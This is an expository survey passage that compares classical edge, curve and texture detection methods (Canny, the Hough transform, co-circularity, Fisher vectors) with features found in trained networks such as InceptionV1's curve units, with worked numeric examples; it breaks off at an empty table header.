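Martin and colleagues learned how to combine the cues from 200 photographs in which people had marked the boundaries. With the brightness, colour and texture differences B, C and T each divided by its standard deviation, the probability of a boundary is

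P = 1 / (1 + exp(3.08 − 0.31B − 0.53C − 0.44T))

A colour difference of 3 alone gives a probability of 18%. If all three differences are 3, the probability is 68%. Decision trees, support vector machines and other more complex classifiers did about equally well, so the improvement came more from the cues than from how they were combined.

The combined detector clearly outperformed Canny's on 100 test photographs, mainly because it handled texture better. Hysteresis helped the Canny detector only slightly, mostly at settings where the detector marked few edges. Local methods could not detect some boundaries. In one photograph, for example, people agreed on the top edge of a man's shoulder although nothing in the pixels there indicated it.

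*Contour detection and hierarchical image segmentation* (Arbelaez, Maire and colleagues, 2011) extended this approach with a detector called gPb. The detector also groups pixels across the whole image by spectral clustering, which strengthens boundaries between large regions. A further step turns the result into closed outlines.

### Complex cells and InceptionV1's second layer

One cue that Martin and colleagues tested and dropped was an older measure of brightness edges, oriented energy:

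OE = (I ∗ f<sub>even</sub>)² + (I ∗ f<sub>odd</sub>)²

Here I is the image, and the two filters have the same orientation but differ in phase by 90 degrees. The formula has the same form as the energy model of complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges of one orientation. Unlike simple cells, they tolerate small shifts in the edge's position and respond the same way whichever side is brighter.

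InceptionV1's second layer, conv2d1, has units that behave similarly. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" calls them complex Gabor units. Each takes positive input from several first-layer Gabor units of similar orientation, including pairs with opposite signs. The layer is a 1×1 convolution, so each connection is a single weight, and a unit cannot combine inputs from different positions.

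ReLUs and addition only approximate the energy formula. Let a and b be the outputs of two Gabor filters 90 degrees apart, before any ReLU. For stripes at different positions, a unit that adds one opposite pair computes |a|, and one that adds two pairs computes |a| + |b|:

```
position in the cycle       0°     45°     90°    135°    180°
one pair    |a|            1.00   0.71    0.00   0.71    1.00
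two pairs   |a| + |b|      1.00   1.41    1.00   1.41    1.00
energy      a² + b²        1.00   1.00    1.00   1.00    1.00
```

The response of two pairs still varies by up to 41%, and more phases would make it steadier. Doubling the contrast doubles the ReLU sum but quadruples the energy. The catalogue's description is based on weights and visualizations and includes no measured fit to the energy model. Some of the tolerance to shifts must also come from the max-pooling layer that the network's designers placed between the first and second layers.

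HOG tolerates reversed contrast because its unsigned bins combine opposite gradient directions, and it tolerates shifts because it pools gradients within cells. In complex Gabor units, combining the responses of filters with different phases helps with both.

A single first-layer unit cannot detect both an edge and its contrast-reversed copy. A linear filter's responses to the two have opposite signs, with its responses to random noise in between, so no single threshold separates both edges from the noise. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, confirmed this with edges in random colours. A single unit trained to distinguish them from noise was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, while a network with three hidden units was right 99.9% of the time.

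A network that can learn such a detector may not do so when trained on photographs. Le and Kayal showed the same kind of stimuli to a trained VGG-16 and measured the accuracy of the best unit in each layer. It was about 56% in the first layer, 60–63% in the second and 87–98% in the third, depending on the orientation of the edge. These are upper limits, because Le and Kayal chose each unit's threshold to suit the test images. By this test, VGG-16 reaches the stage one layer later than InceptionV1.

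A network can be sensitive to reversed contrast even if some of its units tolerate it. A smaller VGG network classified 82.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 32.7% of their negatives. Le and Kayal then replaced its first layer with units that take the absolute value of an edge filter's response in each colour channel and add up the results. Accuracy fell to 77.5% on ordinary images but rose to 76.3% on negatives. The ordinary network had evidently relied on colour and the sign of contrast, even though it could have ignored both.

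In InceptionV1's third layer, conv2d2, about a quarter of the units detect lines. They respond more strongly to one long line than to the several parallel stripes of a Gabor pattern. A 3×3 convolution builds them from edge units at neighbouring positions. The first units that detect small curves and corners also appear in this layer. All of these units still respond moderately to partial matches, such as, for a line unit, a short curve that touches the line at one point.

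### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen units in the next layer, mixed3a, respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or coarsely patterned area on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes them as surprising, unlike the edge and curve units one would expect in a vision system.

High-low frequency detectors respond most often to photographs of a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the metal lattice of a microphone or the small feathers on a hummingbird's head. But they also respond to the line where brushed metal meets a shiny screen on an MP3 player, and to the text of a watermark. They therefore detect a change in texture whether or not it marks the edge of an object.

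To test this directly, the researchers made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the patterns' spatial frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees. A unit that responds when the fine pattern is on the left does not respond when it is on the right, and another unit covers that case.

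The weights show how the network builds these units. Their strongest inputs from conv2d2 fall into two groups, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones. All the detectors use the same two groups and differ mainly in where they place them. Each column of weights roughly follows the pattern 1, 2, 1, which reminded the researchers of a Sobel filter. An idealised detector would have these weights:

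```
on fine-texture units      on coarse-texture units
   1    0   -1                -1    0    1
   2    0   -2                -2    0    2
   1    0   -1                -1    0    1
```

If the fine-texture units output 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and the coarse-texture units output 0 on the left and 1 on the right, the detector's total is 4 + 4 = 8. An evenly textured area gives 0, whether fine or coarse. The detector therefore acts as a gradient filter on maps of texture instead of brightness.

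The researchers checked the two groups by non-negative matrix factorisation. This approximates the table of weights, with one row per input channel and one column per position, as a sum of two products, each combining a list of channels with a map of positions. The channels in one list responded to fine patterns and those in the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation, and one map was nearly the negative of the other. The same two groups appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, including where there is no equivalent of the narrow 1×1 layer that first compresses the input in InceptionV1 and might have forced the result.

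The researchers found units of this kind about 29–33% of the way through the networks they compared. They also found likely examples in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scenes, so the units do not depend on ImageNet's categories.

The classical texture cue also compares the two sides of a dividing line, but its texton histograms can separate horizontal stripes from vertical ones of the same width. An idealised high-low detector would miss that boundary, because both sides are equally fine and its inputs do not depend on orientation. The high-low detector is closer to the second round of the scattering transform, which applies a coarser wavelet to a map of how strong the fine stripes are and also responds where fine texture begins or ends. InceptionV1's texture cues are not limited to coarseness, however, because a few units in conv2d2 compare different textures on their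 two sides.

### InceptionV1's boundary units

High-low frequency detectors feed mainly into boundary units in the next layer, mixed3b. Of the 20 mixed3b units most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries. Others respond to line-like and curve-like shapes, bumps or textures.

Boundary unit 345 detects vertical boundaries. It takes positive input from edge units, colour-contrast units, line-end detectors, and high-low frequency detectors arranged along a vertical line. It responds about equally whichever side has the finer texture. The network thus records the direction of a change and then discards it, as it does with the sign of contrast in the complex Gabor units. Negative weights make some units respond less when the texture changes across an area that should belong to one continuous object.

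InceptionV1's boundary units resemble the detector of Martin and colleagues more than Canny's. Like Martin's detector, they combine changes in brightness, colour and texture across a dividing line and ignore the direction of those changes. InceptionV1 learned its combination from category labels, without any examples of boundaries. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does not report how well the units match outlines drawn by people, so this evidence does not establish whether they would work as a boundary detector on their own.

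The studies of InceptionV1 also report no thinned edge map, no pair of fixed thresholds and no step that follows an edge from pixel to pixel. A ReLU with a bias cuts off weak responses, but it passes on the strength of the others, and neighbouring positions can all respond to the same edge. Researchers did not look for these steps systematically, so their absence from the published accounts is weak evidence that the network lacks them. There is also little reason to expect them, because a classifier's later layers can use broad, graded responses directly, whereas Canny's detector thins edges for a later program that needs a clean drawing.

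### Networks trained on human-drawn boundaries

Training a network to draw boundaries encourages thin edges more strongly. *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* (Xie and Tu, 2015) introduced HED, which starts from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Xie and Tu removed its last pooling layer and fully connected layers, and attached an output to each of the five remaining stages. Each output predicts a complete edge map, enlarged to the size of the image, and a final layer combines the five maps using learned weights.

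About 90% of the pixels in the training drawings are not edges, so a network could be right most of the time by marking nothing. Xie and Tu therefore weighted each pixel's error by the share of pixels in the opposite class. Errors on edge pixels have a weight of about 0.9 and errors on other pixels about 0.1, which gives the two classes equal influence. They counted a pixel as an edge only if at least three people had marked it.

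Boundary detectors are usually tested on BSDS500, a set of 500 photographs, each with boundaries drawn by several people. The test set contains 200 of these photographs. Precision P is the share of pixels marked by the detector that match a human boundary, and recall R is the share of human boundary pixels that the detector finds. A marked pixel can match a human boundary up to 0.75% of the image diagonal away, or about four pixels. The score is F = 2PR/(P + R), calculated at the single threshold that gives the best result over the whole dataset.

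Xie and Tu's five outputs allow features at different depths of the network to be compared. The first output, which covers only 5×5 pixels around each point, scored 0.595, about the same as the 0.600 they report for Canny. The fourth scored 0.740, and the fifth, which is too coarse to place edges accurately, scored 0.606. The weighted combination of all five scored 0.782. Training on the boundary drawings adjusted the whole network, so these scores do not measure what the original VGG-16 could detect.

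*MatchED* (Çetinkaya, Kalkan and Akbaş, 2026) compares later detectors with and without the usual post-processing. The table combines its figures with those of Xie and Tu.

| Detector | What people designed and what training set | Score after thinning | Score without thinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canny | Designed throughout | 0.600 | – |
| gPb with closed outlines | Designed cues, learned weighting | 0.726 | – |
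| Structured Edges | Designed features, learned decision trees | 0.746 | – |
| HED, retrained | Learned filters | 0.788 | 0.588 |
| BDCN (2019) | Learned filters | 0.817 | 0.636 |
| EDTER (2022) | Transformer | 0.824 | 0.698 |
| SAUGE (2025) | Built on the large segmentation model SAM | 0.847 | 0.700 |
| SAUGE with MatchED | As above, with learned thinning | 0.846 | 0.854 |

People score 0.80 when one person's drawing is compared with the others'. The newer networks score higher, but the comparison favours them. Each person draws one set of lines at their own level of detail, while a network can learn the average of many people's choices and is then scored at its best threshold.

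Canny's score depends heavily on the implementation. *Fast Path, Exact Path* (2026) reports 0.508 on the same test images for the version in OpenCV, a widely used vision library. *From the Superderivative to a Relative-Gradient Edge Operator* (2026) reports 0.679 on the 100 validation images with the blur tuned for each image, and 0.658 with the same blur for every image. A well-tuned Canny detector may therefore be much closer to the cue-combining detectors than it appears in the table, though still well below the recent networks.

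Designed features still helped when the input included depth data. Xie and Tu also tested HED on indoor scenes with depth measurements. Training on raw depth brought no notable gain, but first converting it into three designed measurements (horizontal disparity, height above the ground and the angle of the surface to gravity) raised the score from 0.720 with colour images alone to 0.746. They attribute this difference partly to the small amount of training data.

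The learned detectors still depend on a classical step to produce thin lines. HED uses non-maximum suppression, and *Amped* (2026) applies it to all its predictions before scoring them. The standard procedure then thins any lines still more than one pixel wide. Without these steps, HED's score falls by 0.20 and SAUGE's by 0.15. The procedure does not include Canny's hysteresis because the benchmark applies a single threshold at a time.

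Networks draw thick lines partly because people mark the same boundary on slightly different pixels. If the drawn line could be in any of three neighbouring positions, a network reduces its expected error by giving all three a moderate probability. Newer architectures have not removed the problem. DiffusionEdge, which *EasyControlEdge* (2026) describes as generating edge maps by repeated diffusion-based refinement, produces thinner lines than most, but post-processing still raises its score from 0.749 to 0.834.

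MatchED replaces classical thinning with a small network of about 21,000 weights. During training, a program pairs each boundary pixel marked by a human with at most one nearby predicted pixel, favouring predictions that are close and confident. If three neighbouring pixels respond to the same line, only the paired one counts as correct, and training pushes the other two towards zero. As the table shows, SAUGE then did slightly better without classical thinning than with it. PiDiNet, a small convolutional detector, also improved, from 0.789 with classical thinning to 0.800 without it, while a third detector, RankED, did slightly worse. The network learns the thinning, but Çetinkaya and colleagues designed the rule that allows each line only one response, which Canny also required in 1986.

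## Curve detection

An edge detector marks pixels but does not identify which ones lie on the same curve. Classical programs find curves in a separate step, either by counting edge pixels' votes for possible circles or by linking edge fragments whose directions fit a single arc. InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves, and their weights resemble the linking method, but they output a graded response instead of a centre and a radius.

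### The Hough transform

In 1962 P. V. C. Hough patented a way of finding straight lines by voting. Duda and Hart (1972), in *Use of the Hough Transformation To Detect Lines and Curves in Pictures*, simplified the method and extended it to other curves. They describe a line by the angle θ of its perpendicular and its distance ρ from the origin:

x cos θ + y sin θ = ρ

The program divides the possible values of θ and ρ into a table of cells, each representing a line. Each edge pixel adds one vote to every cell whose line passes through that pixel, so a cell with 40 votes represents a line through 40 edge pixels. With 10,000 edge pixels and 180 values of θ, voting takes 1.8 million calculations. Comparing every pair of pixels would find the same lines, but there are about 50 million pairs.

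A circle needs three numbers, the centre (a, b) and the radius c:

(x − a)² + (y − b)² = c²

Suppose every circle has a radius of 5 and a centre at whole-number coordinates. Each edge pixel then votes for 12 possible centres, because 12 grid points lie exactly 5 units away from it. Take the pixels (11, 6), (9, 10), (6, 11) and (3, 2), which lie on one circle, and a stray pixel at (12, 12). Their 60 votes fall as follows:

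```
centre    (6,6)   (3,7)   (8,2)   (9,15)   (11,11)   (14,10)   46 others
votes       4       2       2       2         2         2       1 each
```

The true centre, (6, 6), stands out although most of the circle is missing. If the radius is unknown, the table needs a third dimension, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 100 values for each parameter, lines need 10,000 cells, circles need a million, and ellipses, which have five parameters, need ten billion.

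The size of the cells also affects what the program finds. Duda and Hart looked for the edges of a box in a 120×120 picture, using angles 20 degrees apart. All nine lines that passed the threshold of 35 votes were real, but the program missed two edges. One had too few pixels, and the other lay between two of the angles. Lowering the threshold to catch one of them would also have added a false line. The method counts votes without checking whether pixels are next to each other, so scattered, unrelated pixels can add up to a line. A later paper, *Finding circles by an array of accumulators*, describes a method that also handles approximate circles and arcs that vary in brightness.

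Edge direction can reduce the number of votes. The centre of a circle lies along the gradient, so for a known radius each edge pixel needs to vote for only two centres, one on each side of the edge.

For a fixed radius, circle voting is a convolution. The total at a possible centre is the number of edge pixels on a ring around it, which a ring-shaped filter can compute from an edge map. A convolutional network could therefore do the voting with one filter per radius. Finding the highest totals and their coordinates would take further steps.

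### Edge fragments that fit one arc

Linking methods start from short edge fragments with estimated directions. *Trace Inference, Curvature Consistency, and Curve Detection* (Parent, 1986) tested pairs of fragments for co-circularity, meaning that both are tangent to the same circle. Two such fragments make equal and opposite angles with the line that joins them. If they are 10 pixels apart and tilt by +30 and −30 degrees from that line, they fit a circle of radius 10 / (2 sin 30°) = 10 pixels. If both tilt by +30 degrees, they are parallel and no circle fits them.

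Each fragment starts with a confidence between 0 and 1, based on the response of a line filter. The program adds up the confidences of compatible neighbours and adjusts the fragment's own confidence to match this support. It sorts the neighbours into classes by curvature and counts only the class with the most support, because pieces of two different curves could otherwise reinforce each other. Parent ran two rounds of this process on images that included a fingerprint, blood vessels in the brain and logging roads seen from a satellite.

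The size of the neighbourhood involves a trade-off. With a large neighbourhood, Parent's program could follow a curve through noise so strong that the curve was almost invisible at close range. But a 45-pixel-wide neighbourhood also straightened a small bump that a 15-pixel-wide one had preserved.

In *On the Computational Neurobiology of Curve Detection*, Zucker, Dobbins and Iverson (1990) presented the method as a possible model of the visual cortex. In their account, fragments that are inconsistent with the estimated curvature also lower each other's confidence values. A second stage turns the fragments into curves by placing a short flexible curve, or spline, on each fragment and letting the spline slide into position and grow to three times its initial length. The overlapping splines together cover the whole curve with a precision finer than one pixel.

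### Ten curve units in InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI spent months studying a family of ten units in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer and published their results in 2020. Each unit prefers curves of a different orientation, with a radius that Olah and colleagues put at around 60 pixels. Cammarata's team chose curves as a test case because researchers widely agree that networks contain edge detectors but disagree about units for more complex features. InceptionV1's training did not directly reward curve detection.

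Much of the study concerns one unit, 3b:379, which belongs to a family of curve detectors. Feature visualization always produced curves for this family, even when the researchers asked for varied images. On ImageNet photographs, the unit is active in only 11% of cases. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and strong responses are exponentially rarer than weak ones.

Images chosen at random from each level of response showed a steady progression. The strongest responses came from curves like the one in the visualization, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. Curves turned more than 45 degrees gave the most negative values.

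Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly contained clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To check, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each mixed3a response by the weight connecting it to 3b:379, which gives its contribution to the unit's response, and visualized the results. The curves in the photographs, such as the rims of the clocks, accounted for the response.

Cammarata also labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. The four labels were curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve (one turned by more than 45 degrees) and unrelated image. The labels separated cleanly by strength of response, and the strongest responses were almost all to curves.

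The weak responses are harder to interpret. They are so much more common than strong ones that most images labelled as curves appear to produce little or no response. Labelling errors among the weak responses would dominate any estimate of the share of curves that the unit finds, so the researchers did not give one. Instead, they measured how much each group of images contributes to the unit's average activation. For example, if a unit gives 100 responses of 1 and 10 responses of 20, the strong ones make up only 9% of the responses but 67% of the total activation (200 of 300).

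By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the activation of 3b:379. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. The contribution pictures revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, and for such cases the researchers call the unit a superhuman curve detector. This evidence is partly circular, because the pictures show what mixed3a units detect, and some of those units are curve detectors themselves. The hand labels are independent of the network, but they all come from Cammarata, one of the researchers.

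### Drawn curves and angles

Photographs are not labeled with the orientation and radius of their curves, so Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves and varied both. The strongest responses to these simple drawings were up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average response to photographs. The curves that produced them resembled the unit's visualization in orientation and radius.

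The units are selective for orientation but respond to curves with a wide range of radii. They even respond partially to straight edges, which are arcs of infinite radius, within a narrow range of directions. They respond to tightly curved arcs over a wider range of orientations, because a tight arc turns through more directions within the unit's field of view, and a full circle contains curves of every orientation.

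Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference to the units' response. They do respond slightly more strongly to curves with different colours on the two sides, which appears in the visualizations as bright, opposite hues on either side of the curve.

A unit that responds to anything with roughly the right direction would pass many of these tests. To check for this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. The unit responded when either line matched a tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when the angle looks most like the curve. Gradually rounding off the corner raised the response further. The unit responds partially to pieces of a curve and more strongly as they form a smooth arc, much as support builds up in a linking method.

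To test the whole family, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activated one unit. As that unit's response faded, the response of the unit with the next orientation rose. Drawn curves gave the same pattern, so the units detect rotated versions of one feature.

### How the weights form a curve unit

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Curve Circuits* how earlier layers produce curve responses. Gabor-like units feed rough line units, which in turn feed cleaner line units and small early curve units. Line units and early curve units then combine to form the large curve units of mixed3b.

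The last step uses a 5×5 grid of weights for each early curve unit. For a mixed3b unit that prefers arches, an idealised version of two of these grids looks like this:

```
on small arch-shaped curves       on small cup-shaped curves
  0    1    1    1    0             0   -1   -1   -1    0
  1    0    0    0    1            -1    0    0    0   -1
  1    0    0    0    1            -1    0    0    0   -1
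  0    0    0    0    0             0    0    0    0    0
  0    0    0    0    0             0    0    0    0    0
```

If small arches produce a response of 1 at all seven marked positions in the first grid, the total is 7. If the line wobbles and small cups replace the arches at three positions, the total drops to 4 − 3 = 1.

The real weights follow the same layout. Olah and colleagues found that early units connect to late units of the same orientation through a curve of strong positive weights, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. Early units of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc. If the early unit is turned slightly relative to the late one, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where its direction fits better. These grids are simplified, because InceptionV1 compresses the channels before the 5×5 convolution, and Olah and colleagues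 multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU between them.

This arrangement is close to co-circularity. In both methods, a piece of edge supports a curve if its direction matches the curve's tangent there, and a piece that bends the wrong way counts against it. But Parent derived the compatibility of two fragments from geometry and applied the same step repeatedly, while InceptionV1 learned its weights and makes a single pass through layers with different weights. Parent also used separate curvature classes for tight and gentle bends, whereas a mixed3b curve unit responds to both.

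Curve units become cleaner from layer to layer. In conv2d2, some respond to several small nested arcs. Cammarata and colleagues believe these units help later ones tolerate different radii. Curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. These weak responses disappear in mixed3b, as one would expect from negative weights on opposing curves. By mixed4a, many curve-like units are better described as detectors of particular objects. One appears to detect upward-facing curves but actually responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

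To test this explanation, Cammarata and colleagues set all the weights of a small network by hand, working from their understanding of the method rather than copying InceptionV1's values. The curve circuit has around 50,000 weights, too many to guess individually. On drawn curves, the artificial units responded approximately as the real ones did over a range of radii and orientations. The artificial units were less robust to colour and texture, so the hand-set weights explain how InceptionV1 detects a curve's shape better than how it ignores those properties.

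### Rotated copies of the same weights

The researchers did not have to design ten separate circuits, because the weights repeat. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this pattern in InceptionV1 and call it equivariance. Rotating the image has roughly the same effect as exchanging one curve unit for another. If T rotates a unit's preferred orientation by a certain angle, the weights obey

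W<sub>a→b</sub> ≈ W<sub>T(a)→T(b)</sub>

The weights between two units therefore depend mainly on the angle between their orientations. The 5×5 grid also rotates, so rotating the arch-preferring unit by 90 degrees turns its row of positive weights into a column. The clearest examples are four curve units spaced 90 degrees apart, which Olah and colleagues selected for their clean weights.

InceptionV1's curve detectors include rotated copies of the same filter, as does a classical filter bank, where a designer produces the copies by rotating one formula. InceptionV1 had to learn its rotated copies separately because convolution builds in only shifted copies. Their orientations are less evenly spaced than those in a designed bank.

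Olah and colleagues also trained a network whose design forced half of the units to come in 16 rotated copies. They did not tune it, and its accuracy was very poor, but training still produced curve detectors.

Later circle units take input from curve units of all orientations, arranged around a common centre. The same pattern of weights builds small circle units from small curves in an early layer and large ones from large curves in a later layer. This is the network's closest counterpart to the Hough transform, which detects circles of a fixed radius by summing edges of the right direction around a ring. But each layer's circle units cover only a limited range of sizes, and the network has no table of all possible radii.

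### Differences from classical curve finders

Barely visible changes in the orientation or radius of a drawn curve can alter a curve unit's response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues found the same fragility in the Gabor-like units of conv2d1, so curve units may partly inherit it. The Hough transform has a similar problem, since a small shift can move votes across the border of a cell. But the votes usually land in a neighbouring cell, where a program can look for them.

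**Combing.** Curve units respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. No classical method described above rewards such lines. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible reasons but do not clearly favour one. Many real curves have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. The lines might also help the network detect fur, or the preference might be a side effect of how the network excludes curves that belong to a repeating texture. Curve units in networks trained on the Places365 scene dataset show the same preference, so ImageNet's categories probably don't fully explain it. There is weak evidence of a similar preference in a macaque monkey. When researchers searched for the image that most excited a neuron in visual area V4, one of the best was a round shape with lines protruding from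 it.

The ten units together cover most orientations but leave two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other mixed3b units, called double curve detectors, respond to curves in two orientations and help fill these gaps.

The Hough transform returns a centre and a radius, which give an equation for the curve, whereas the ten curve units return only ten response strengths at each position. Each unit responds to curves of many radii, so a program cannot read the radius directly from any one of them. Some other designs represent curvature explicitly. In 1970 Kunihiko Fukushima simulated a six-layer network whose output was roughly proportional to the curvature of a line, whatever its orientation. *Constant curvature modeling of abstract shape representation* (Baker and Kellman, 2021) presents a model of human vision that converts the points on a boundary into connected segments of constant curvature.

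A follow-up to that model, *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape*, describes designed curve units called arclets. Each consists of three Gabor filters placed along an arc. Arclets come in six sizes, each with six degrees of bending to each side and one straight version. The arclet that responds most strongly therefore indicates how sharply a contour bends. Arclets build curves from oriented edges, as mixed3b units do, but the model uses a separate arclet for each curvature.

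### Tracing curves with InceptionV1

Cammarata and colleagues also tried using the curve units to trace curves. They calculated which mixed3a responses had activated the curve units in a photograph and visualized them as a line drawing. The result separated curves and lines clearly, but combing added unwanted marks at right angles to them. The researchers think editing the weights might remove these marks.

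A second prototype adjusted the equation of a spline, instead of individual pixels, until the spline produced the desired responses in the network. For butterflies, it used a group of units that had been found to respond to butterflies in many photographs, and it fitted splines to the butterflies without anyone marking the outlines. The network can therefore be used to obtain an explicit equation, but only through an optimisation step that InceptionV1 does not perform when it classifies an image.

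The researchers did not compare their prototypes in detail with existing curve-tracing programs. They thought classical algorithms made for this task would probably do better.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing orientations

The ten units leave gaps between the orientations they cover. InceptionV1 may detect curves in those gaps poorly, or it may represent them with combinations of units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for such combinations.

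A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list of responses x at one image position as

x ≈ b + Σ f<sub>i</sub>(x) · d<sub>i</sub>

Here b is a constant list, each d<sub>i</sub> is a pattern of responses across the layer's units, called a feature, and the non-negative number f<sub>i</sub>(x) is the strength of that pattern. An encoder calculates all the strengths in one step, typically with a layer of weights and a ReLU. Training adjusts the encoder and the patterns to reduce the error in rebuilding x plus a penalty of λ times the total strength. The penalty keeps most features inactive, as in Olshausen and Field's program.

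Suppose a layer has three units, and a left-facing curve produces the responses (1, 2, 0) while a right-facing curve produces (1, 0, 2). The first unit responds equally to both, so on its own it looks like a double curve detector. If the features are instead d<sub>1</sub> = (1, 2, 0) and d<sub>2</sub> = (1, 0, 2), the responses (3, 6, 0) equal 3d<sub>1</sub> + 0d<sub>2</sub>, which gives the left-facing curve a strength of 3 and the right-facing curve a strength of 0.

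Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, using responses from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. Positions with large responses were more likely to be chosen, because most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce little activity. The autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b had eight times as many features as there were units. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5×5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve units.

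Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. Gorton confirmed this with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. The network therefore represents at least some of the missing orientations, and the gaps are partly a result of studying units one at a time.

One double curve unit split mainly into two single curve features and one double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature weakened and the single curve features strengthened, which supports the suspicion, although the double curve feature did not disappear. Gorton presents these results as early examples and did not test systematically how often features are clearer than units.

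### A continuous range of orientations

A sparse autoencoder tends to learn a separate feature for every rotated version of a pattern, because it can then describe each curve with one active feature. The number of curve features therefore depends partly on the method. Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* revisits InceptionV1's curve units with a method that groups features into blocks. The method penalises the number of active blocks rather than active features, so the features inside a block can vary together.

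Fel and colleagues found one block that follows the rotation of a curve smoothly through all angles. They argue that single units and ordinary autoencoder features give a fragmented picture of this continuous range. The block also contains components that vary at different rates as the curve turns. For a curve at angle θ, an idealised version of the first two pairs would be

```
first harmonic       cos θ,   sin θ
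second harmonic      cos 2θ,  sin 2θ
```

The second harmonic, cos 2θ, has the same value for a curve and for the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. For example, cos 2θ is 0.5 at both 30 and 210 degrees, while cos θ is 0.87 at 30 degrees and −0.87 at 210. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why the orientations of some families of units repeat every 180 degrees. The second harmonic might also explain the echoes in conv2d2 and mixed3a, since adding a little of it to the first harmonic produces a small second peak at 180 degrees.

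The first harmonic behaves like the classical horizontal and vertical derivatives, which also vary as the cosine and sine of an edge's direction. Ten overlapping curve units and a smooth range of angles describe the same responses, so the network does not necessarily lose the orientation of curves that fall between units.

### Curve units in other networks

Olah and colleagues show curve detectors from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and report that such low-level units also form in networks trained on Places365. They call this evidence anecdotal because they had not studied the other networks as closely as InceptionV1, and a unit that looks similar might have quite different weights.

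Vision transformers provide a stronger test, because they combine information from different patches without convolution. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three such networks. In the second layer of a transformer trained on labels, they found features that each respond to curves of one angle and together cover all angles. A network can thus develop a family of rotated curve detectors without the 5×5 convolutions that InceptionV1 uses to build them.

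However, the transformer's early features do not respond equally at all positions. A first-layer feature for L-shaped corners responded when the corner fit inside one patch but not when it was split between patches.

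## Visual words, object parts and global shape

Edges and curves alone are not enough to identify an object. In their last stages, some classical systems counted typical patches regardless of position, and others matched templates of an object's parts in roughly the right places. Trained networks resemble both in some ways. Researchers still dispute how much networks rely on the arrangement of patches, and the answer differs between older and newer networks.

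### Visual words

A bag of visual words, the simplest classical encoding, describes an image by how often each visual word appears in it, much as a document can be described by its word counts. The visual words are typical patches, found by clustering descriptors from many training images. Cutting the image into pieces and rearranging them leaves the counts the same, except for patches that straddle a cut.

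A linear classifier then gives each visual word a fixed weight per category. Suppose each wheel adds 2 to the score for "bicycle" and each saddle adds 1. A bicycle with two wheels and a saddle scores 5, while a picture of five loose wheels scores 10. Each patch's contribution is independent of the rest of the image, so such systems are easy to interpret but do not account for how an object's parts fit together.

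### Fisher vectors

A plain count does not record how well the descriptors match their word. A Fisher vector adds this information. It models the descriptors in the training images as a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters, where cluster k has a mean μ<sub>k</sub>, a standard deviation σ<sub>k</sub> and a share w<sub>k</sub> of all descriptors. For an image with N descriptors x, it computes two values per cluster:

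u<sub>k</sub> = 1/(N√w<sub>k</sub>) · Σ q<sub>k</sub>(x) · (x − μ<sub>k</sub>)/σ<sub>k</sub>

v<sub>k</sub> = 1/(N√(2w<sub>k</sub>)) · Σ q<sub>k</sub>(x) · [((x − μ<sub>k</sub>)/σ<sub>k</sub>)² − 1]

Here q<sub>k</sub>(x) is the probability that x belongs to cluster k, so a descriptor between two clusters counts partly towards each. The first value measures whether the image's descriptors lie to one side of the cluster's centre, and the second whether they are more or less spread out than usual. Take a cluster with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and three images that each have two descriptors in it. Leaving out the constants in front, the averages are:

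```
descriptors    count    average offset    average squared offset - 1
   1, 3          2            0                      0
   3, 3          2            1                      0
   2, 2          2            0                     -1
```

The counts are the same for all three images, but the other two columns distinguish them all. The formulas apply separately to each of the D numbers in a descriptor, so K clusters give a list of 2KD numbers.

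### Network responses in a Fisher vector

A Fisher vector can use any list of numbers as a descriptor, including the responses of a network's channels at one position. *Deep Filter Banks for Texture Recognition and Segmentation* (Cimpoi, Maji and Vedaldi, 2014) took these descriptors from the last convolution layer of a trained network. It compared the result with SIFT in a Fisher vector and with the usual way of reusing a network, which takes features from a fully connected layer. VGG-VD is a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet.

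| Test | SIFT, Fisher vector | VGG-VD, fully connected layer | VGG-VD, Fisher vector |
|---|---|---|---|
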